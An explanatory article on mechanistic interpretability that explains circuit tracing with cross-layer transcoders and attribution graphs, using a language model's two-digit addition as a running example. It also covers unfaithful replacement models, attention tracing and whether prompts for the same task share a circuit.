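# Global and local understanding of neural networks: training dynamics, circuit tracing and feature interactions

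## Three questions about a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers today mainly study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but not the rules the trained model follows. Those rules are encoded in billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training changes a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting text. Researchers therefore have to work out the rules from the weights.

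Some researchers trace how a trained model computed its answer to one prompt, the text it receives. Others look for a description of the model's parts that holds for any prompt, and others go back through training to see how those parts formed. These kinds of results are easy to confuse.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. It then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Given the prompt "36+59=", a model that adds correctly gives its highest logit to "95".

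Almost all current language models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which turns the incoming stream h into h′ = h + Attn(h), and an MLP part, which then turns h′ into h′ + MLP(h′). (The formulas leave out a rescaling step.) Because the layers only add to the stream, its final value is the embedding plus everything the layers added, and a researcher can split a late result into the contributions of earlier parts.

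Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and each earlier one. It gives a large share of its attention to positions whose keys match the query well, and copies a transformed version of the information there into the current position's stream. This is how the operands in a sum reach the "=" sign. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) replaced the output of one component of Meta's Llama3-8B at a time with that component's output on a different sum. Very few heads affected the answer much, and each of those copied information from a single operand or operator position to the last position.

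MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. The layer then multiplies these activations by another matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. Nikankin and colleagues could read the correct answer off the last position only from layer 16 onwards, where the MLP layers computed it. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the sums right.

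Once training is over, the weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. The activations change with every prompt.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. The structure is usually a direction, and the further the activation vector extends along it, the more active the feature is.

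The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions but for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can use those to store more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, activity in one feature registers faintly in others. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

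Researchers separate overlapping features by training a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions, usually many more than the space has dimensions, chosen so that a weighted sum of only a few of them approximates any given activation vector. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one to imitate the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The dictionary has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. A dictionary is therefore an approximation to the model, and the feature labels are a further approximation, because people write them by looking at text on which the features are active.

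A circuit is a set of features, or of heads and MLP layers, and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Public series of checkpoints, such as those of the Pythia models, let researchers repeat an analysis at many points in the same training run.

### One feature, three questions

One example is a feature for "the answer ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues found features of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they studied how it adds two-digit numbers. There are several, but this example treats them as one.

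**What did it do on this prompt?** On "36+59=", features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for the pair, written _6+_9, where the underscore stands for any digit. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other features give a rough sum, somewhere near 92. Together, the two paths favour 95. Researchers read these steps off an attribution graph, a map of the active features on one prompt and their effects on each other, and then test them by intervening on the model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, activity along the last-digit path fell, the estimate of the sum's size remained, and the model answered 98, which combines the last digit of 9+9 with the tens digit of the original sum. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, while the same logic predicts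 92, so the explanation is incomplete even for this prompt.

**What does it do on all inputs?** Ameisen and colleagues tested this exhaustively for plain sums by running all 10,000 cases of a+b with both numbers from 0 to 99 and recording each feature's activity on every one. When they examined the connections between features active on these sums, they found that the ends-in-5 feature takes input from several table entries, including 7+8 as well as 6+9.

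The intermediate table is there because no feature that takes the two numbers directly as input can pick out all the sums that make 5 and only those. Such a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, so its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. If 1+4 and 2+3 both put it above its threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must do so too, and neither of those makes 5.

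Plain sums are a small part of a language model's input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the _6+_9 feature active in astronomical tables and academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the model's _6+_9 features with a _9+_9 feature, its prediction for the year changed to 1998. The same kind of feature can also have more than one role. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4+5 still push towards the answer 9, as in a plain sum, but they also feed later steps that use 9 to reach 27.

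**Why did training produce it?** Everything so far concerns a finished model. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?" Naomi Saphra, a co-author, draws the same distinction in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Suppose a neuron is active just before a model produces French, and raising its activation makes the model produce more French. These observations don't explain why the model came to work this way.

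Answering such a question requires observing training or changing it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed it to study an ingredient of the running example, the last digit of a number. They trained transformers of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and tested whether a simple linear classifier could tell a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 after training on ordinary text. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer fitted the words around them, the score fell substantially. When they replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only the overall frequencies, it fell to chance. The architecture mattered too, since an LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance even on the unaltered text. These results are good evidence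 about where last-digit information in embeddings comes from, but only indirect evidence about a feature for the last digit of a *sum*, which a model has to compute in later layers.

Another question is when a structure formed, which researchers can determine from training checkpoints without learning why it formed. Nikankin and colleagues examined a model's arithmetic neurons at successive checkpoints. Simple numerical patterns like those they had found in the finished model were present early and gradually converged on their final form.

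### The same connection on two prompts

The answers to "36+59=" and "47+28=" are 95 and 75, so the ends-in-5 feature should be active on both prompts. The connection to it from the _6+_9 feature has the same strength on both, because that strength depends only on the weights, but it affects the ends-in-5 feature only on the first. If the strength is 0.5 (an invented figure) and _6+_9 is active at a level of 4 on the first prompt, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. On the second prompt _6+_9 is inactive and contributes 0 × 0.5 = 0, and the entry for 7+8 supplies the input instead.

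If _6+_9 is active exactly where its label implies, the network uses the connection on 200 of the 10,000 sums. Of the other 9,800, 800 also have answers ending in 5. A perfect trace of "36+59=" would give no information about these 800.

A single prompt can also be misleading about what a feature represents. On "36+59=", both the _6+_9 feature and the ends-in-5 feature are active, so either label would fit either feature. Ameisen and colleagues report making this mistake with examples from ordinary text. They took a _6+_9 feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of what came next in those examples. Testing "47+28=" would have distinguished the two, since its sum ends in 5 but its numbers don't end in 6 and 9.

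Reading the connections directly can only partly replace running prompts. The connection strength of 0.5 is the same for every input, but we can't tell from it how often the _6+_9 feature is active, or whether the two features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that are never active together on real text can still have strong connections. Researchers call these fixed strengths virtual weights, and sorting the useful ones from the rest is a hard problem.

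None of this establishes when or why the connection formed. A connection with a strength of 0.5 at the end of training could have formed in the first tenth of the run or the last. It could have come from tables, references or worked sums in the training text. Conversely, someone who knew the week in which the connection formed, and the documents responsible, would still have to run the network on "47+28=" to find out that the connection plays no part there.

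### Local, global, and the axis of time

An explanation is local if it concerns one input and global if it concerns all inputs. An account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 for "36+59=" is local, while an account of everything the ends-in-5 feature does, in sums, references and anywhere else, would be global. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also uses "global" for a description of a network that does not depend on context. Nobody can test every possible string, so in practice "all inputs" has to mean a large sample of realistic text.

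The use of "local" and "global" varies. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) contrasts local explanations of one input with "global capability circuits". Its example of a global capability is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A circuit of that kind covers many prompts but only one task. Another example is the arithmetic circuit of Nikankin and colleagues, which accounts for 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance on their arithmetic prompts but does not show what the same neurons do in a paragraph of French. Such circuits lie between local and global, and it is clearer to call each one a circuit for a task.

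"Local" also has a meaning unrelated to inputs. It can refer to the neighbourhood of one point in parameter space, where each point is a possible setting of the model's weights and training moves the model from point to point. The local learning coefficient, for example, measures how fast the volume of nearby settings with low loss (prediction error) shrinks as the permitted loss goes down. Researchers normally compute that loss over a whole body of text, so the coefficient is local in parameter space but covers many inputs.

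Whether a study covers training history is separate from whether it is local or global. A researcher can study one input or all inputs, at one checkpoint or at a hundred. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues that is both local and historical. It followed the predictions for one million individual tokens, each in its own context, through five training runs. The curve of average loss is also historical, but it pools all the text, so it can fall smoothly while the loss on particular tokens jumps.

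## Tracing the computation on one prompt

The account of "36+59=" in the previous section came from circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025. They developed it on an 18-layer research model called 18L and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a sparse dictionary, which makes the computation on any one prompt simple enough to write as sums of products and draw as a graph.

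### A substitute for the MLP layers

MLP layers are hard to trace through because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. A feature usually involves many neurons, so its effect on a later feature depends on the state of all of them, and therefore on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem with transcoders, which are wide layers with few active features that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Transcoders can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, unlike the more familiar sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the same activation vector they read and so describe only what the model represents at one point.

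Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer ℓ reads, and y_ℓ the MLP's true output. The transcoder computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1ℓ a_1 + D_2ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓℓ a_ℓ

The encoder matrix E_ℓ has one row for each feature at layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, which gives the feature activations a_ℓ. The decoder matrix D_kℓ holds the vectors that features at layer k write at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the resulting estimate of y_ℓ. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

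reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_ℓi‖ · a_ℓi)

Here a_ℓi is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, d_ℓi is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, further activation barely increases the loss, and the loss is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The formula includes the length ‖d_ℓi‖ because training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

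Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths through the graph because their features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, need a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1, and the average path through the graph was 2.3 steps long instead of 3.7. However, cross-layer transcoders need many extra decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

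### The replacement model and its local version

A trained transcoder can replace all the MLP layers. The resulting replacement model computes attention as usual but uses the transcoder's estimate for every MLP output. An error at one layer alters the input to the next, and the transcoder was not trained on such altered inputs, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues found that with their largest dictionary for 18L, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50 per cent of the time.

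That was a fairly hard test, because they used only tokens that 18L predicts correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Other researchers report higher figures under other conditions. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 per cent token accuracy for GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7 per cent of tokens, but the prompts came from the paper's own memory tasks. These percentages depend so much on the choice of prompts that they can't be used to rank the dictionaries.

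An agreement rate of 50 per cent is too low for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns (how much each head attends from each position to every other). They also freeze the denominators of the normalisation step, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer. At every layer and position, they then add an error term equal to the MLP's output minus the transcoder's estimate. If the MLP adds 10 along some direction and the transcoder adds only 8, the error term adds the missing 2.

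The local replacement model's activations and logits now match the original model's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the dictionary is good. A transcoder that always produced zero would also give an exact match, because the error terms would then contain the whole MLP output.

### Edges and pruning

The only nonlinearities left in the local replacement model are the features' own thresholds. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. A source feature s contributes to a target feature t the amount

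A_st = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the source's activation and w_st is the strength of the connection on this prompt. One part of w_st is the fixed virtual weight from the previous section, which runs directly through the residual stream. The other part runs through attention heads and changes with the attention patterns. Written out,

w_st = Σ_ℓ d_sℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the last layer before t reads. The vector d_sℓ is what s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that t reads, and J_ℓ is the fixed linear map that carries a change in the stream from layer ℓ to the point where t reads. A single backward pass from t gives all the contributions to t.

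Take the previous section's example, in which the _6+_9 feature contributes 2 to the ends-in-5 feature. If another feature contributes 0.7, a third contributes −0.4 and an error term adds 0.3, the total input is 2.6. With a threshold of 1, the ends-in-5 feature is active at 2.6. (All these numbers are invented.)

An attribution graph shows such contributions as edges. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't show what produces the errors. The graph omits inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can affect the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining an invented answer may require explaining why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues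 found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Each edge is now a share of its target's input, and multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. If one feature supplies half the input of another, which supplies a fifth of the input to the answer's logit, this path has a strength of 0.1. With the shares in a matrix S, the strengths of paths of every length add up to

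B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

The researchers rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top ones, which together account for about 80 per cent of that influence. They then prune the remaining edges similarly, with a threshold of 98 per cent. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and changing them affects how much the graph explains. They measure this by completeness, the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens in the graph. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the graph before pruning by computing incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features.

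Researchers do the rest of the work by hand, labeling the features and grouping similar ones into "supernodes", which are the boxes in published diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping with clustering methods, but none produced all the groups they needed.

### The trace of 36+59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" contains the last-digit path already described, which runs through the _6+_9 feature, and shows in more detail how the model computes the rough sum. Early features for each number's approximate size feed features that work like a coarse addition table. These features and a moderately precise path, which uses more exact information about the numbers, produce the estimate near 92. A feature for sums ending in 95 then combines this estimate with the last digit.

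The two results can determine the answer together. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, which is three away, and 85, which is seven away, so an estimate that is off by one or two still leads to the right one.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one supernode at a time in the original model. They reversed the sign of its features' activations, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. When they suppressed the features for a number's approximate size, the size estimate weakened while the last-digit path stayed intact. Suppressing the features for a number's last digit weakened the last-digit path and left the size estimate intact. When they suppressed the _6+_9 features, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5, as expected if the size estimate remained but the last digit was lost. Suppressing the feature for sums ending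 in 95 spread the answers over a wider range.

The estimate near 92 is not enough to explain why the model answers 98 after the 6 is suppressed, because 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the unchanged 9 in the tens place to other signals about size, and they warn against reading much into the exact digits.

Some of these results were almost certain in advance. The experiments keep attention frozen, so if the graph has an edge from one feature to another, suppressing the first will nearly always weaken the second. The effects further along are the real test. Suppressing the 6 was bound to weaken _6+_9, but it could have failed to weaken the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, or could have disturbed the size estimate. The team also usually suppressed several features together, in layers chosen for the largest effect. The experiments therefore support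 the broad division into a path for size and a path for the last digit much better than they support any single edge.

### How well graphs predict the model

Completeness credits a graph for each step it explains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the stricter replacement score as the fraction of the input tokens' influence on the answer that passes through no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder's graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37.

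Path length probably explains much of that difference. If features and tokens supply 80 per cent of the input at every step, a two-step path avoids error nodes 64 per cent of the time, and a four-step path only 41 per cent. Cross-layer transcoders also do better on average across Ameisen and colleagues' set of 260 prompts. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares ways of choosing which features stay active and finds a smaller effect. On 100 prompts, allowing 360 active features per token across all layers together, rather than a fixed number in each layer, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

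A replacement model with a higher replacement score can be worse at matching the original model's predictions. In a joint review of replications by several organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between their predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score as a measure of how well a transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs. It argues that researchers should care more about the replacement model as a whole, which should explain the behaviour without corrections and respond to disturbances as the original does.

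Ameisen and colleagues ran two tests of this last kind. On 20 prompts, they switched off the features in the graph one at a time and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. The size of the change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. (A value of 1 would mean that the two measures rank all pairs in the same order.) This is good evidence that the graphs identify the connections that matter. But both measures ignore sign, so the result doesn't show that the graphs can distinguish excitation from inhibition.

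In the other test, they made the same small change to the local replacement model and to the original, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, though the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences compounded over the following layers. The local replacement model matched the direction of the effect better than its size, and results were worse with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model would rescale a residual stream that had grown too large and the local replacement model can't. Claims about how one feature affects another a few layers later are therefore more reliable than claims about long chains of features.

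### Right answer, wrong mechanism

A transcoder can match an MLP's output while computing it differently, just as two sorting algorithms can sort the same list through different steps. Training a transcoder to match the true MLP output at every layer limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's, but *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which it differs anyway.

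The example is a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned features that matched these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made about 5 per cent of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned a feature that detected this list and produced the whole output, because training penalises one active feature less than three. The network has no such feature and handles the list like any other. An attribution graph for that input would therefore make it look as if the network had memorised the list, when it had not.

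Olah, who describes the work as preliminary, also tried to fix this by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian (how its output responds to small changes in the input) and the network's. In this example, the penalty removed the memorised feature.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a problem caused by writing across layers. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks that both are true. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table from the inputs and wrote the final answer directly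 into the second layer's output, so a graph based on this transcoder would show one step, although the network takes two.

The sparsity loss encourages this shortcut. It depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows only with the square root of their number when the vectors are equally long. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has only twice the decoder norm of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would incur about four times the penalty of one. Training can therefore reduce the sparsity loss by using early features in place of later ones.

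Language models show signs of the same tendency. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. The researchers also traced how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the answer to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

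Critics questioned how much the toy example shows. One objected that a single layer can compute the same function, so it may not matter that the transcoder uses only one. The researchers answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the model solved the task, and this model used two steps. Another critic thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and wanted to see the transcoder give wrong outputs on inputs other than the 16 it was trained on. The researchers thought the test worthwhile, but replied that two different algorithms could give the same output on every input.

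The proposed remedy is also uncertain. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's decoder vectors separately, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to many layers. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3, a family of open models, saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

The toy example shows that a cross-layer transcoder can reconstruct a model perfectly and still hide a step. The evidence from language models is weaker. The toy example has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table can be small. Nobody knows the true mechanism behind the licence completion, so the per-layer graph could be the misleading one. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different teams, and some of their disagreement may come from differences in training.

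Ameisen and colleagues had already noted a related problem in the Copenhagen example. With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. This reinforcement is missing from the cross-layer graph, so the graph is unfaithful if the original model works that way.

The individual lookup-table entries in the trace of 36+59 may be partly a product of the dictionary. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs for addition show lookup tables. The review's explanation is that training a transcoder preserves information but not geometry, so the transcoder can "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate features. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a helix also encodes both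 a number's size and its last digit.

Goodfire's replication compared a graph with a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a year later than 1711. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire found features clearly related to larger numbers, but some of the most influential promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was. One promoted 62 even when the war had started in 1790. The dictionary may split up the computation differently from the neurons, or the result may come from measuring each feature separately.

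### Why the model looked there

Circuit tracing freezes attention, so its graphs show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model picked out that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The suppression experiments don't show this either, because they also keep attention frozen.

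Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recovered part of the missing explanation. Before softmax, the score that determines how much a head attends from position q to position k is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the streams at the two positions and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder can write each stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the formula then gives a separate term for each pair of features, one at each position. If features i and j are active at a_i and a_j and have directions f_i and f_j, their term is a_i a_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j). Listing the largest terms shows which pairs made the head attend where it did. The researchers call these terms QK attributions.

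They also need to know which heads carried a given edge. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore based their graphs on autoencoders at every layer of the residual stream. Each edge then spans only one layer, and they can calculate each head's contribution to it. The disadvantage is that features no longer have linear effects through MLP layers, which transcoders were used to provide.

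In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads copies the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the first "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features that these heads use to find "Sally" made the model stop repeating the name and predict typical names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features. In the graph, these features trace back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide how the model combined the two.

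The method also shows that when the model is asked whether 18+5=23, it has features at "23" for numbers that go up in steps of 5. Some heads attend to the second number in the sum when it fits this pattern, and others attend to it when it doesn't. The same heads help the model determine whether a banana is yellow. The model does not appear to calculate the sum and compare it with 23, so a trace of how a model answers "18+5=" would be a poor guide to how it checks the same sum.

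QK attributions explain a head's score for one position, but softmax makes the head's attention to that position depend on its scores for the other positions too. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because its scores for other words are low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The method also gives little information about the effect of word order.

### What open tools can trace

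*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used open implementation, a library that takes a single prompt and a set of existing transcoders, either per-layer or cross-layer. It builds and prunes the graph, then lets the user intervene on features. The library has been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and people without their own hardware can run it on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, a preliminary step that takes a lot of compute.

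The original method, with frozen attention, also works on models that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to models that generate images.

Open tools for tracing attention are more limited. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could produce graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. These graphs use a method from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, that replaces both the attention layers and the MLP layers with sparse substitutes. For each attention feature, the tool lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another. Another approach is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically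 Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, after which 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90 per cent of the attention effects in its graphs.

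## Extending traces from one prompt to all inputs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. To learn what the same features do on other prompts, researchers can trace many prompts and compare or combine the graphs. They can also read the fixed connections between features from the weights.

### Do prompts for the same task share a circuit?

An average of many traces is informative only if the traces describe the same mechanism. Much earlier work on circuits assumed they do. Researchers collected prompts for one task, averaged the importance of each connection, and called the result the circuit for that task. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on indirect object identification, where a model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary.

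ACC++ traces attention without a dictionary. It starts with a head that attends from one position to another, then looks for the earlier components that caused it to do so. Singular value decomposition splits the head's matrix W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query position and one for the key position. Because the stream at each position is a sum, the method can measure what each component wrote along each direction, a contribution called a signal.

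They then estimate how much each signal adds to the head's attention after softmax, which accounts for competition from other positions. They remove the largest signals one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and they repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals. The method can't explain why an MLP layer wrote a signal.

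The test set had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The giver is named first in half of the prompts, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and second in the rest. The researchers traced every prompt that a model answered correctly and compared the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. Two circuits with ten items each, five of them shared, have 15 distinct items and a distance of 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67.

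In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped by wording instead. Gemma 2 2B showed a weaker pattern, and its circuits for prompts with the same template differed about as much as circuits across the whole dataset. Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task.

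The circuits look more or less different depending on how finely one describes them. The groups were most distinct when the researchers compared edges together with the directions the signals used, and less distinct when they compared only components or only edges. Many parts recur across circuits. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 in layer 5 receives nearly the same signals for both name orders. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the answer to the end of the sentence, also appears in both circuits, but its inputs differ. When the giver comes first, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head attends to that mark. When the giver comes second, the recipient is the first item, and the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are tentative. In Pythia-160M, typical circuits for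 two wordings matched almost head for head, and only the words at the attended positions changed. The claim that there is no single circuit therefore applies more strongly to GPT-2 Small than to Pythia.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Ge, Zhu and colleagues had already noticed subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 Small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a sharper split in the same model. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits for individual sentences formed two groups with almost no overlap.

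But a model may contain several components that do the same job, so two circuits can share few components and still work in the same way. A better test is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and run it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, with 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to evaluate it. Circuits stayed faithful across the variants of a task in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first entity in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for arithmetic had no such failures.

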